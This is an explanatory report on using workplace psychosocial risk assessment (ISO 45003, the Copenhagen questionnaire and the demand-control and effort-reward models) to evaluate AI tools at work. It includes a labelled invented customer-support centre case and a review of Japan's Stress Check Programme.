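# Using workplace psychosocial risk assessment to evaluate AI deployments

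## Psychosocial hazards and the two kinds of assessment

In a psychosocial risk assessment, an employer finds out whether the way it organises work could make people ill, then changes the work and checks the result. The word "psychosocial" covers whatever affects workers through the mind and through dealings with other people, such as workload, pace, supervision, job security and bullying. The United Nations' *Let's ensure a healthy psychosocial working environment* groups these hazards with physical, chemical and biological ones as something workplaces have to manage.

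Software now shapes many of these conditions. *Psychosocial risks at work* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) reports that in 2025, 48% of EU workers said digital tools set the speed or pace of their work, and 28% said the tools had increased their workload. Some of these tools assign tasks, monitor workers and score the results, which researchers call algorithmic management. So employers already have a procedure for assessing some of an AI system's effects on people. Whether it is good enough for this purpose, and whether it could also serve people who use AI at home, depends on what it measures.

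### From a noisy machine to an unreasonable target

Safety officers use four terms: hazard, exposure, risk and control measure. Suppose a metal press is loud enough to damage hearing. The noise is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. Exposure is how much of the noise a person meets, how often and for how long. An operator who stands beside the press all day has high exposure, and a visitor who walks past has almost none. Risk is how likely that exposure is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A control measure is a change that removes or reduces the risk, such as a quieter press, a screen around it, shorter turns at the machine or ear defenders. Safety practice ranks ear defenders last because they do not reduce the noise around the wearer and work only if each person wears them properly every day.

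A hotel might expect each cleaner to finish eighteen rooms in a shift when most people can do fourteen. That target is a psychosocial hazard, meaning a feature of how work is designed, managed or carried out among people that can harm health. Exposure is how far the target exceeds what a cleaner can manage, on how many shifts a week and for how many months. Risk is how likely exhaustion, depression or worse is, and how severe it would be. The hotel can lower the target, hire more staff or let cleaners decide which rooms can wait. It can also offer a course in coping with stress, which is equivalent to giving workers ear defenders against noise. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, uses the same ranking in *Psychospołeczne środowisko pracy* (2026), the Polish edition of its global report on the psychosocial working environment, with changes to the organisation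 of work first and help for individuals as a supplement.

The comparison holds up well, except in two respects. First, psychosocial hazards are harder to measure. A sound meter gives the same reading whoever holds it, but no instrument can measure whether a target is unreasonable. Working hours are easy to count, as the ILO points out, but many other hazards depend on how workers experience them, so researchers mostly measure those by asking workers. Second, dose is harder to interpret. Loud noise is bad for everyone's ears, but a short period of pressure can improve attention and performance. Pressure does damage when it lasts or keeps returning without time to recover. A psychosocial assessment therefore has to cover how long pressure lasts, how it accumulates, and the other conditions of the job, because cleaning the same eighteen rooms affects a cleaner with a helpful supervisor differently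 from one who fears dismissal.

### Two theories behind the hazard lists

Most lists of psychosocial hazards owe a good deal to two theories of which features of a job do the harm.

Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model in 1979. In this model, demands are workload and time pressure, and control is the authority to make decisions about one's work and the chance to use one's skills. He argued that high demands are most dangerous when control is low, a combination he called job strain. A surgeon and a hotel cleaner may both be rushed, but the surgeon decides far more about how the work goes. Later researchers added social support from supervisors and colleagues to the model, and called job strain without such support iso-strain.

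Researchers usually measure demands and control with a questionnaire, split the answers for each at the median, and count as strained everyone with above-median demands and below-median control. This is convenient, but it defines strain relative to the other people in the study. One part of the model's central claim also has little support. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) found three studies that tested whether high demands and low control multiply each other's effect on the heart, and none detected such an effect. Both can stay on a hazard list, but the heart studies give an employer little reason to think that a bit more discretion will cancel out an impossible target.

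The effort-reward imbalance model grew out of interviews that Johannes Siegrist and colleagues held with young and middle-aged men recovering from a first heart attack. The team repeatedly heard of men who had worked very hard and then lost their job or their standing in it. Siegrist (2026), in *Effort–reward imbalance at work and health*, reports that the team compared 380 such patients with a healthy group of similar size and found significantly more events such as a promised promotion that never came among the patients. The resulting theory treats a job as an exchange in which workers put in effort and expect money, status (which includes job security and promotion) and esteem in return. Ill health becomes more likely when effort is high and the return is low. Siegrist added a personal element, over-commitment, for people who cannot stop pushing themselves, whether because of temperament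 or pressures such as piecework.

The arithmetic is simple. A questionnaire yields an average score for effort and one for reward, and the researcher divides the first by the second:

effort-reward ratio = average effort score ÷ average reward score

A ratio of 1 means a balanced exchange. A worker who averages 3.6 on effort and 2.4 on reward has a ratio of 1.5. The health effect appears only above 1, so studies usually compare the top third or quarter of workers with the rest.

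The two models overlap, since effort and demands are similar concepts, but they can identify different problems in the same AI system. For example, an employer might introduce software that leaves workload and discretion unchanged but makes promotion depend on a score that nobody can explain. An assessment using Karasek's model would largely miss this problem, while one using Siegrist's would identify it as a loss of reward.

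### How strong the link to illness is

*Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence on job strain and the heart. It pooled individual records from 197,473 people, 15% of whom reported job strain. Over an average follow-up of seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk was 23% higher for people with job strain (relative risk 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37), which amounts to three or four extra cases a year among 10,000 strained workers. The excess risk was 16% in the previously unpublished data the study included, against 43% in the published data, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish larger effects.

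A second worry is that the participants described their own jobs. People who are already unwell or low may judge their jobs more harshly, which could by itself produce a link between "bad" jobs and disease. One way round this is a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives each occupation an average score from surveys or expert ratings. Bonde and colleagues, who reviewed 26 studies, put the overall relative risk at 1.14. It was 1.18 where participants rated their own jobs and 1.06 where researchers used a matrix, with a confidence interval (0.99 to 1.13) that includes no effect. The ILO maintains that self-reports give results comparable with those from matrices, but that looks too generous for heart disease. However, matrices tend to hide real effects because they give every hotel cleaner the same score, including those with a decent manager.

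In the largest single study to use a matrix, *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.66 million Danish employees and found a 10% higher risk of the disease among those in high-strain occupations. But the risk was 20% higher both in the year after strain began and, oddly, in the year after it ended. A matrix assigns strain by occupation, so a change in strain will often mean a change of job. The upheaval itself may do some harm, or people whose health is failing may move to easier work. Bonde and colleagues point out that the baseline association vanished once the analysis took education into account. They conclude that the evidence for a causal link is limited and that any true effect is probably small. Nobody has yet completed a large workplace trial that could settle the question.

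The figures are higher for depression. Siegrist reports that effort-reward imbalance is associated with about a 65% higher risk of depression, based on 20 reports that followed workers over time, and about a 50% higher risk of heart disease, based on nine studies. Siegrist devised the model, and most of this research again relies on workers' own accounts. Depression can make people view their jobs more negatively, and following them over time reduces that problem without removing it. There are few well-designed intervention studies, and they have documented health benefits only for burnout and high blood pressure.

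This evidence justifies treating overload, low control and poor reward as hazards worth reducing, but it is nowhere near enough to predict how many heart attacks a new scheduling tool will cause.

Global estimates do attempt a calculation of that kind for all workers together. The ILO estimated in 2026 that psychosocial risks at work account for 840,088 deaths a year: 783,695 from heart disease and stroke and 56,393 from mental disorders. It counted five risk factors, namely job strain, effort-reward imbalance, job insecurity, working weeks of 55 hours or more, and bullying. For each one the analysts took from surveys the share of workers who face it, and from earlier reviews how much it raises the risk of disease. These two numbers give an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if the exposure did and if the link were causal. They then applied the fractions to figures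 for deaths in 2021. With p for the share of people exposed and RR for the relative risk, the standard formula is:

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p × (RR − 1))

The result is very sensitive to RR. With the 2012 study's 15% exposure and RR of 1.23, job strain accounts for 3.3% of coronary disease. With the RR of 1.06 from the matrix studies, the share falls to 0.9%, which removes nearly three quarters of the deaths. Cardiovascular deaths make up about 93% of the ILO's total, and causation is most disputed for these deaths, although job strain is only one of the five factors behind them. Survey data are also thin for poorer countries and for informal work. In *Workplace stress epidemic killing 10,000 people a year*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) estimated 6,190 deaths from coronary heart disease and 4,843 suicides a year in the EU and the UK, while the ILO estimates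 112,410 deaths for Europe and Central Asia. The ILO's region is larger and its total includes stroke, but the region is not ten times larger. The figure of 840,000 is best read as an order of magnitude, and perhaps a high one.

Survey answers are weaker evidence, but they are closer to what a workplace assessment collects. For *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, commissioned interviews with more than 28,000 workers in March and April 2025. In the EU, 29% reported stress, depression or anxiety that their job had caused or made worse. These are workers' own judgments about cause, not diagnoses, and the figure counts a stressful month the same as a serious illness. Still, it shows that the complaint is common, which is reason enough to ask about it.

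### Starting from the system or from the people

An AI impact assessment is a documented review of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations that use AI to carry out one kind, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessor starts with a particular system, asks what it is for, what data it uses and whom it could affect, and then looks for possible harms such as discrimination, error or loss of privacy. In a psychosocial assessment, the assessor starts with a group of people, asks about their workload, their say over the work and how others treat them, and then looks for causes, of which software may be one. If the hotel uses a program to assign rooms, the first assessor will check whether it treats cleaners with disabilities unfairly and what happens when it gets a room wrong. The second will ask the cleaners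 how their shifts go, and may learn that they no longer swap rooms to help each other, or that the main problem is two unfilled vacancies. Either assessor can miss what the other finds, because an accurate and unbiased program can still exhaust people, and a survey that finds exhausted cleaners may never trace the exhaustion to the program. Existing safety rules do not close this gap by themselves. HCAMag's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns* reports an ILO working paper's finding that safety frameworks often do a poor job of capturing the surveillance and loss of autonomy that AI can bring, because many laws still concentrate on physical hazards.

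### Workers and users

Workers and users both deal with AI systems every day, but workers encounter systems that their employer deploys, while users choose AI products, such as chatbots, in their own lives. A worker may have no choice about the system, but the employer controls the conditions, knows who is exposed and for how many hours, and can change work targets. The employer is also usually the duty holder, meaning the law makes it responsible for managing the risk. It can survey the staff, who may have a union or safety representative to speak for them.

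Little of this exists for a chatbot user. The company controls the product and may hold a record of every conversation, but it knows little about the person's sleep, friendships or state of mind, and cannot control most of them. Users choose when to use the chatbot, do so in private, and can in principle stop at any time. That freedom makes heavy use hard to interpret, since long hours with a chatbot may cause loneliness or result from it. Control measures are also awkward because the feature that worries an assessor may be the user's favorite, whereas hardly any cleaner wants eighteen rooms.

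The theories also fit users less well, because they were designed around jobs. It is hard to say what would count as a demand on someone who talks to a chatbot for company in the evening. Effort-reward imbalance is easier to apply outside work. Siegrist cites studies that apply it to housework, caring for relatives, voluntary work and school, and one in which people who felt under-rewarded both at work and in their social activities had a higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. In all of those cases, the exchange is with other people, who can fail to give something back. The effort-reward model offers no ready way to determine what a person puts into a chatbot or what would count as a fair return.

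## ISO 45003 applied to an AI tool in a customer support centre

ISO 45003 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2021) is the closest thing employers have to a common method for psychosocial risk assessment. It covers jobs in general, for employers of every size and in every sector. It lists AI, along with the spread of connected devices, among the outside changes an employer should watch, but none of its hazard headings is about AI. An employer with a new AI tool therefore has to go through the tool's functions one by one and work out which ordinary hazards each creates or removes.

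### Guidance that goes with ISO 45001

ISO 45003 is a companion to ISO 45001, which sets requirements for a health and safety management system, including a written policy, named responsibilities, audits and regular review by senior managers. Outside auditors can certify an employer against ISO 45001. ISO 45003 contains only recommendations, not requirements, for dealing with problems such as workload, bullying or surveillance within that system.

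BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification. In BSI's *ISO 45003 Webinars* (2021), panellists giving their personal views said that a guidance standard such as ISO 45003 cannot lead to an accredited certificate, although BSI would offer an unaccredited one. They added that standards are voluntary unless a law or contract cites them. A firm that claims to follow ISO 45003 may therefore have done a great deal or almost nothing, and an outsider has to look at what it did.

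ISO 45003 is five years old, and ISO put it under periodical review on 15 April 2026. In such a review, national standards bodies decide whether to keep a standard, revise it or withdraw it. No revision seems to have started, since ISO lists a working group for revising ISO 45001 but none for ISO 45003. ISO 45001, the parent standard, will change sooner. According to DNV, a certification company, national bodies received the draft revision in mid-June 2026 for a twelve-week ballot, and publication is likely in the second half of 2027. BSI reads the draft as giving more attention to mental health. That could matter more than a new ISO 45003, because accredited auditors check against ISO 45001, not ISO 45003.

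### The method, from consultation to review

An employer begins by consulting workers, who can give their views but cannot veto decisions. ISO recommends continuing the consultation at every later stage, through a safety committee where one exists and directly with staff in small firms. Senior managers should protect people who report hazards from reprisals. They should also expect some apathy, possibly left over from earlier failed initiatives.

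The employer then looks for hazards. ISO suggests reading job descriptions, analysing tasks and schedules, watching people work, holding interviews and group discussions, using questionnaires, and reviewing records of sickness absence and staff turnover. If records could identify someone, the employer should pool them.

The hazards fall into three groups. "How work is organised" covers hazards such as conflicting roles, too little say over the speed and order of tasks, unpredictable hours, insecure contracts and badly handled change. It also covers machine pacing, where a machine sets the speed of the work, as well as having too little to do and unused skills. A tool that takes over the interesting part of a job can therefore create a hazard by reducing the workload. "Social factors" covers how colleagues, managers and customers treat a worker, including bullying, harassment, unfair decisions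 and unrecognised effort. ISO lists "misuse of digital surveillance" here, under supervision. "Work environment, equipment and hazardous tasks" covers noise, bad lighting, dangerous places and unsuitable or unreliable equipment.

The next step is to assess psychosocial risk, which ISO defines as a combination of how likely workers are to be exposed to a hazard and how severe the resulting harm could be. The usual approach is slightly different because it uses the likelihood of harm rather than of exposure. If support agents use an AI tool all day, exposure is certain, so only severity is left to judge under the ISO definition. It is more useful to estimate how much exposure the tool adds and for how many people.

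Employers should understand the source of a harm before choosing control measures. ISO 45001 ranks removing the hazard first, then replacing or reorganising the work, then rules and training, and personal protective equipment last. The employer then monitors the results, audits the process, reports the findings to senior management and repeats the cycle. ISO also gives guidance on managing change and on procurement, so employers should ideally assess an AI tool before signing the contract.

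### An invented support centre

The support centre in this example and all its figures are invented, but the questionnaire is real. The centre has 400 agents who answer calls about home broadband, in four offices of 100. In October 2025 the company gives an AI tool to the 200 agents in two offices and leaves the other two as they are. The tool picks the caller for each agent and connects the call as soon as the previous one ends. It scores the agent's tone of voice from 0 to 10. It also puts a suggested reply on the agent's screen while the customer is talking.

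In August, before the launch, a safety officer and two elected staff representatives interview a dozen agents who have tried the tool for a week. They are surprised by a complaint that experienced agents now get nearly all the angry callers, because the routing software has detected that these agents are good at calming people down. The safety officer compares what the agents describe with ISO's hazard list and chooses the questionnaire scales that measure each hazard.

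| Function | What agents describe | Hazards on ISO's list | Questionnaire scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns calls | No gap between calls; the best agents get the angriest callers | Machine pacing; no influence over the speed or order of work; working with aggressive or distressed people | Influence at work; work pace; emotional demands |
| Scores tone | Agents act cheerful for the score; nobody can explain why a call got a 6 | Misuse of digital surveillance; lack of constructive feedback; lack of fairness | Demands for hiding emotions; vertical trust; organizational justice |
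| Prompts replies | New agents find answers faster; experienced agents must give a written reason for ignoring a bad prompt | Underuse of skills; role conflict; unreliable equipment | Influence at work; possibilities for development; role conflicts |

Much depends on settings. A tone score that only the agent can see is a different thing from one that decides the bonus, even if the software is identical. The tool can also reduce hazards. Unclear guidance and a lack of information are both on ISO's list, and the prompts may help with both, particularly for someone in their first month. If newcomers gain and veterans lose, the average will hide it, so the centre plans to report the two groups separately as long as each is large enough to keep individuals anonymous. (An AI impact assessment of the same tool would be more likely to start with whether the tone score marks down certain accents.)

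### Measuring exposure with the Copenhagen questionnaire

The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, or COPSOQ, is a set of short questions that workers answer about their own jobs. Danish researchers developed it. An international network has maintained it since 2007 and lets workplaces use it for free. National teams translate and test it for their own countries. *Validation of the third version of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire for Portugal*, for example, drew on 7,506 workers.

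In the middle-length international version, the four questions on "influence at work" cover how much influence workers have on decisions about their work, how much work they do, what they do and how they do it. The score is the average of the four answers, with "always" worth 100 points, "often" 75, "sometimes" 50, "seldom" 25 and "never/hardly ever" 0. An agent who answers "sometimes" twice and "seldom" twice scores 37.5, and moving one answer by one step changes the score by 6.25 points.

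Burr, Berthelsen and colleagues (*The Third Version of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire*, 2019) tested the current version of the questionnaire on 23,361 employees in six countries. They tested the influence scale only in Spain and Turkey, where the average score was 42. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to its questions correlate, was 0.80, above the usual minimum of 0.70.

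*COPSOQ III. Guidelines and questionnaire* (COPSOQ International Network, 2021) sets out the rules for using the questionnaire at work. An employer should not start unless it means to act on the results. Answering is voluntary, and a response rate below 60% may be a sign that workers are not engaged. Everyone who took part has a right to see and discuss the results. Employers must leave the questions as they are, but the questionnaire has only one question about new technology making the worker redundant and none about automated monitoring. The centre therefore puts its own questions about the tool on a separate page and reports the answers separately.

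Anonymity also makes it harder to measure how much each person has changed, because somebody has to match that person's two questionnaires. The centre therefore hires an outside occupational health service, which gives every agent a code, keeps the key to itself and sends the company only group averages.

### Calculating the effect of the tool

The agents answer the questionnaire in September 2025, a month before the launch, and again in September 2026. In each group 160 of the 200 agents answer both times, a response rate of 80%. Average influence at work falls from 48 to 38 in the offices with the tool. In the other two offices it falls from 49 to 47, perhaps because it was a bad year for everybody. The company subtracts that second fall, since it happened without the tool:

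effect of the tool = (38 − 48) − (47 − 49) = −10 − (−2) = −8 points

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Chance also plays a part in any average, so the estimate needs a margin of error. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, meaning that a typical agent's change is about 20 points away from the average change. Then:

standard error = 20 × √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 2.24

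95% interval = −8 ± 1.96 × 2.24 ≈ −12.4 to −3.6

On this calculation the tool has reduced agents' influence, by something between about 4 and 12 points.

The interval is too narrow, though, because the formula treats the 320 agents as 320 separate pieces of evidence. In fact they come from four offices, and people in the same office share a manager, a rota and a mood. Berthelsen, Westerlund and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III and Establishment of Benchmarks*, looked at this kind of clustering among 1,818 employees at 51 Swedish workplaces. Their measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from which workplace people belong to, and they treat 0.05 as a small to medium effect. That looks harmless, but in large groups it adds up. A standard correction multiplies the variance by:

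1 + (respondents per office − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95

The standard error grows from 2.24 to about 4.97, and the interval becomes roughly −17.8 to 1.8, which includes zero. With only four offices, the usual multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to about −29 to 13. The 0.05 is an assumption, and changes over time may cluster less than single answers do, because lasting differences between offices cancel out. But one new office manager would be enough to increase the clustering.

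The company could have avoided most of this at no extra cost by randomly assigning the tool to 20 of 40 teams of ten. The same answers and correlation would then have produced an interval of about −13.3 to −2.7.

A separate question is whether 8 points is a lot. *Determining minimally important score differences in scales of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire* (Pejtersen, Bjorner and Hasle, 2010) compared changes in scores at 14 workplaces with employees' own judgment of whether a programme had made a difference. For influence at work, it recommends treating 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest change that matters, and the standard deviations in its data imply a threshold somewhere between 3 and 6 points. The study used the first version of the questionnaire, and the workplaces were trying to improve conditions, so the threshold for noticing a loss may be lower or higher. Berthelsen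 and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the third version, use a threshold of 5 to 10 points for all scales.

The estimate of −8 is therefore large enough to matter by either standard. It is equivalent to every agent moving down one step on one question and about a third of them moving down a step on another. *High Psychosocial Work Demands, Decreased Well-Being, and Perceived Well-Being Needs*, a study of people working in veterinary academia, gives an average of 50.0 for Canadian workers. The agents with the tool started close to that and ended at 38, which matches the lower of the averages Burr and colleagues found for Spain and Turkey.

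The individual questions help locate the cause. Suppose the effect is −13 points on influence over the amount of work, −12 on how agents do it, −4 on what they do and −3 on decisions about their work, which averages −8. The two largest drops suggest that the causes are the automatic call assignment and the prompts. Single questions are less reliable than a whole scale, so the safety officer checks this in group interviews. The agents there complain that calls arrive back to back and that they have to justify every prompt they dismiss.

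The safety officer can now judge the risk. It affects 200 people on every shift, and they are losing control over work that was already fast. Karasek calls this combination of high demands and low control job strain. That is enough to put the call assignment and the prompts at the top of the list.

### Changing the tool before training the agents

The centre discusses the findings with the staff representatives and agrees on a list of control measures, ranked by how directly each one acts on the hazard.

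| Rank | Control measure | Hazard | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard | Agents press a button when they are ready for the next call; the tool stops connecting calls by itself | Machine pacing | 1 November 2026 |
| 2. Redesign the tool | Prompts appear only when an agent asks for one; the routing software limits angry callers per agent per shift | Loss of influence; working with aggressive people | 1 November 2026 |
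| 3. Change targets and staffing | The target falls from 60 calls a shift to 54, and the company hires to cover the difference | Overload | 1 January 2027 |
| 4. Change the rules | Supervisors see tone scores only as team averages, and nobody uses them for pay | Misuse of surveillance | 1 November 2026 |
| 5. Train people | Agents and supervisors learn where the prompts tend to go wrong | Unreliable equipment | 1 February 2027 |
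| 6. Support individuals | Counselling and lighter shifts for agents who are already unwell | None; it treats the harm | 1 October 2026 |

A button that agents control works like the quieter press because it helps all 200 of them, including those who would never sign up for a resilience course. The ranking shows which measures are preferable, not the order in which to introduce them. Counselling starts first even though it ranks lowest, because people who are ill now should not have to wait for a software change.

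The ranking also runs roughly from most to least expensive, which explains why employers so often start at the bottom. If agents take an average of 45 seconds between calls, the pauses over 60 calls take up 45 minutes a shift, a tenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. With all 200 agents at work, that comes to 150 hours, or 20 full shifts. The company probably bought the tool to save that time. A risk assessment cannot resolve this conflict, but it does show how much time is at stake, and staff representatives can then argue about the amount.

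At the same time, the centre sets the dates for its checks. In December 2026 the occupational health service looks at the call logs, pooled by team, to see whether agents are using the pause. In March 2027 it repeats the group interviews. All four offices answer the full questionnaire again in November 2027, a year after the main changes, because the COPSOQ International Network recommends repeating the survey after one to two years. The company also decides in advance what will count as failure, since without such a rule a disappointing result tends to lead to another survey. If the offices with the tool have not regained at least 4 of the 8 points relative to the others, and the logs and interviews are consistent with that result, the company will stop using the tool to assign calls.

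### Weaknesses of the method

ISO 45003 has no equivalent of a noise limit. An inspector can order an employer to quieten a machine above a certain number of decibels, but there is no minimum score for influence at work below which a job is unacceptable. The COPSOQ International Network acknowledges that there are no accepted exposure standards and recommends comparing results with the average for the working population. This is a weak test because the average job may be harmful, and if the tool lowers scores and every support centre installs it, the average will fall too.

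Some researchers are trying to set limits for questionnaire scores based on their link to illness. Diebig and Angerer (2020), in *Description and application of a method to quantify criterion-related cut-off values*, point out that most questionnaires lack such limits and propose setting them the way doctors set the threshold for a diagnostic test. For every possible cut-off on a scale, the researcher counts how many people with depression it flags correctly and how many people without depression it flags by mistake, then picks the one with the best trade-off. Their first study had only 229 participants. Schäfers, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing cut-off values on COPSOQ scales using depressive symptoms as criterion*, applied the idea to eight scales from the Copenhagen questionnaire, using a German study that surveyed 4,511 employees in 2011 and 2012 and 2,637 in 2017. This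 is the most promising answer to the objection so far, although depression has many causes and any cut-off will misclassify many people.

The support centre can manage without a limit because it wants to know whether the tool made things worse, which the comparison offices help to answer. A limit would still be useful to the agents. At a company where the influence score starts at 70, the same tool might lower it to 62, and the employer could point out that its staff are still well above average.

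Self-report is a more serious problem here than in the heart studies, because the agents know which offices have the tool. Those who want to get rid of it have a reason to answer "never", and those who doubt that the survey is anonymous have a reason to answer "often". Comparing each agent's answers with their own from a year earlier removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament, but not of a reaction to the tool itself. Still, influence at work is partly an experience, which the agents are best placed to report.

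The employer can check the agents' answers against records that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the seconds between calls or the number of prompts agents dismiss. If the gap between calls has shrunk from 40 seconds to 3 and the agents report less influence over their work, it is hard to attribute their answers to grumbling. The tool already collects most of these records, so the centre would be using surveillance data to assess whether surveillance is excessive. For that reason, the occupational health service should handle the logs as well as the answers.

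The method also cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other events that affected only the offices with the tool, such as the arrival of a new manager. The comparison removes only the effects of events common to all four offices, such as a price rise that made customers angry. It also assumes that without the tool, influence would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The centre could have partly checked this by running one more survey six months before the launch, to see whether influence was already changing differently in the two groups. Assigning the tool by lot is better, and so is a staggered launch in which each team gets the tool on a different date, because other events are then unlikely to follow the same pattern.

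The routing software may still send angry callers to agents with the tool and leave easier calls for the comparison offices. Those offices would then have benefited from the tool, so the gap between the groups would overstate the harm. Agents who leave can make the gap understate it. If the 40 people with the tool who did not answer both surveys had lost 20 points each, the average fall in their group would be 12 points instead of 10. So the centre should report how many agents quit in each group alongside the scores.

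The vendor may also update the tool in the middle of the year, in which case the second survey measures the effects of two versions mixed together. The centre can address this under ISO's guidance on procurement and managing change. Its contract can require the vendor to give notice of updates to the routing, scoring or prompts, keep a log of versions, and leave each new function switched off until the safety officer and staff representatives have reviewed it. These measures don't show whether agents will eventually be healthier. Japan's national stress check offers far more data on that question than any single employer could collect.

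## Japan's national stress check and what mandatory assessment achieves

Since 1 December 2015, Japanese law has required every workplace with 50 or more employees to offer its staff an annual stress survey. This Stress Check Programme provides evidence on whether assessing people's work makes them healthier, which an employer should know before applying the method to AI. After eleven years, the survey alone does not seem to have made workers healthier. Changing the work afterwards may help a little, but the law leaves that step optional and few workers see it happen.

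### How the programme works

The programme began as a response to suicide. From 1998 to 2011 more than 30,000 people a year killed themselves in Japan, and by one estimate about 9,000 of them were workers. In 2010 the health minister wanted to add a depression test to employers' existing medical examinations. Psychiatric societies objected that a short questionnaire could not reliably test for depression, and the government switched to measuring stress in general. Mishiba (2022), who advised the ministry on the design, gives this history in *The background and current state of implementing a legal system*. This history explains why the programme is partly a medical check on individuals and partly an assessment of the workplace.

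The employer is responsible for the stress check but cannot run the survey itself. A doctor, a public health nurse or another trained professional must do it, and nobody with power over personnel decisions may handle the answers. Workers may refuse to take part. The ministry recommends the Brief Job Stress Questionnaire, which has 57 questions, or a shorter version with 23. *Usage of the Brief Job Stress Questionnaire* classifies 29 of the 57 as questions about the worker's mood, energy and physical complaints, 17 as questions about the job, nine about support from other people and two about satisfaction. An employer therefore learns more about how workers feel than about what in the job might be causing it.

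Under the ministry's manual, a worker counts as highly stressed with a symptom score of at least 77 on a scale from 29 to 116. A somewhat lower score also counts if the worker reports heavy pressure and little support. The result goes to the worker, and the employer sees it only with the worker's consent. Highly stressed workers can ask for an interview with a doctor, whom the employer chooses and pays, but asking lets the employer know that they need help. The employer must then hear the doctor's advice, which may be to shorten the person's hours or move them to another post, and must not punish anyone for asking.

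The part that most resembles a psychosocial risk assessment is the group analysis, in which the professional pools the answers by department and gives the employer the averages. Groups of fewer than ten need every member's consent. The law imposes only a "duty of effort" here, so employers should try to analyse the results and improve the workplace. During the design stage, the health ministry's *引き続き整理が必要な事項*, a paper on unresolved points, listed three options, which were to make both analysis and improvement compulsory, to make only analysis compulsory, or to make both a duty of effort. The government chose the third, the weakest of them. The paper mentions that group analysis was not yet common, that some workplaces had too few health staff, and that voluntary answers might be too sparse to give accurate averages. By contrast, an employer who fails to report on the checks risks a fine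 of up to 500,000 yen, according to *The Effects of a Workplace Mental Health Screening Program* (Kawamura, 2025).

Workplaces with fewer than 50 workers have so far been required only to make an effort to run the survey. The ministry's *ストレスチェック制度等のメンタルヘルス対策に関する検討会 中間とりまとめ案*, an expert panel's draft report from 2024, shows that 32.3% of them ran it, compared with 84.7% of larger workplaces. An amendment promulgated on 14 May 2025 makes the survey compulsory for smaller workplaces too, starting on 1 April 2028 according to the ministry's leaflet for employers, *ストレスは見えません。チェックしましょう。* (2026). The official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act Partially Amending the Industrial Safety and Health Act*, lists no new duty to analyse the results or act on them in its mental health part.

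### Many answers and few changes

The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *令和７年 ストレスチェックの実施状況* (2026) shows that 79.9% of workers nationally took the check in 2025, well above the 60% warning level used for the Copenhagen questionnaire. But only 0.49% had an interview with a doctor.

*Implementation and effectiveness of the Stress Check Program* (Tsutsumi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reviews 18 papers on the programme. In one survey it covers, about 142 of every 1,000 workers who took the check at larger workplaces in its first year counted as highly stressed, and 26 asked to see a doctor. When asked why they had not asked, 36% of the highly stressed workers said they did not know what use an interview with the doctor would be, 29% felt no need for it, and about one in ten did not want the company to know their results. Only 3.3% of workers who took the check reported any improvement in their working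 environment. That figure is probably too low, because workers may not notice a change that nobody consulted them about.

Employers give a more favourable account. Mishiba cites a ministry survey in which about 73% of the workplaces that ran the check also analysed the results by group, and about 80% of those used the analysis in some way. Among workplaces that used it, the most common uses were cutting overtime (47%) and discussion in the health committee (38%). Only about 5% held workshops where staff planned improvements, which works out to roughly 3% of all workplaces that ran the check. Workshops matter because the better trials of organisational change tested something similar.

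### The survey alone and the survey with changes

Imamura, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the National Stress Check Program on mental health among workers*, recruited full-time workers from an online panel around the time the programme started and surveyed them again in December 2016. Of 3,891 people, 2,492 stayed in the study. In the second survey, they reported whether they had taken the stress check and whether their workplace had carried out an improvement activity afterwards. The researchers measured distress with 15 questions on irritation, fatigue, anxiety and depression, giving a score from 15 to 60.

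| Group | Workers | Distress at the start | Distress a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check nor improvement | 1,342 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Check only | 1,009 | 31.7 | 31.4 | −0.3 |
| Improvement only | 76 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0 |
| Both | 65 | 29.7 | 28.2 | −1.5 |

The check alone made no detectable difference. Imamura and colleagues report a statistically significant but small gain for the 65 workers who had both (p = 0.02, effect size 0.14 standard deviations). Work performance did not improve in any group.

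This is the most quoted evidence for the programme, and it is weaker than the p-value suggests. A test of whether the four groups changed differently over the year found nothing (p = 0.76). The adjusted gap that goes with the p-value is 2.75 points, nearly twice the 1.5-point gain in the table. It is closer to the 2.35 points that separate the two groups when one averages both surveys, so it may largely reflect the fact that these 65 people were less distressed from the start. A rough check is possible by assuming that individual scores typically move by about 9 points from one year to the next:

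standard error = 9 × √(1/65 + 1/1,342) ≈ 1.14

95% interval = −1.5 ± 1.96 × 1.14 ≈ −3.7 to 0.7

That interval includes no effect. Sixty per cent of the group had already had a voluntary stress survey at work before the law, against 14% of those with neither, so they may simply have had better employers. They also reported the improvements at the end of the year, so people who felt better may have been more likely to remember one.

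*Workers' experiences of improvements in the work environment and mental health problems* (Izawa, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger study, followed 7,970 employees for a year and asked which of 24 kinds of improvement they had experienced. Each additional improvement was associated with several per cent lower odds of poor mental health, after adjustment for occupation and personal characteristics. Changes that helped colleagues support one another had the strongest link. However, the study relies on workers' own accounts, and good employers probably make more improvements and also treat people better in ways that the checklist misses.

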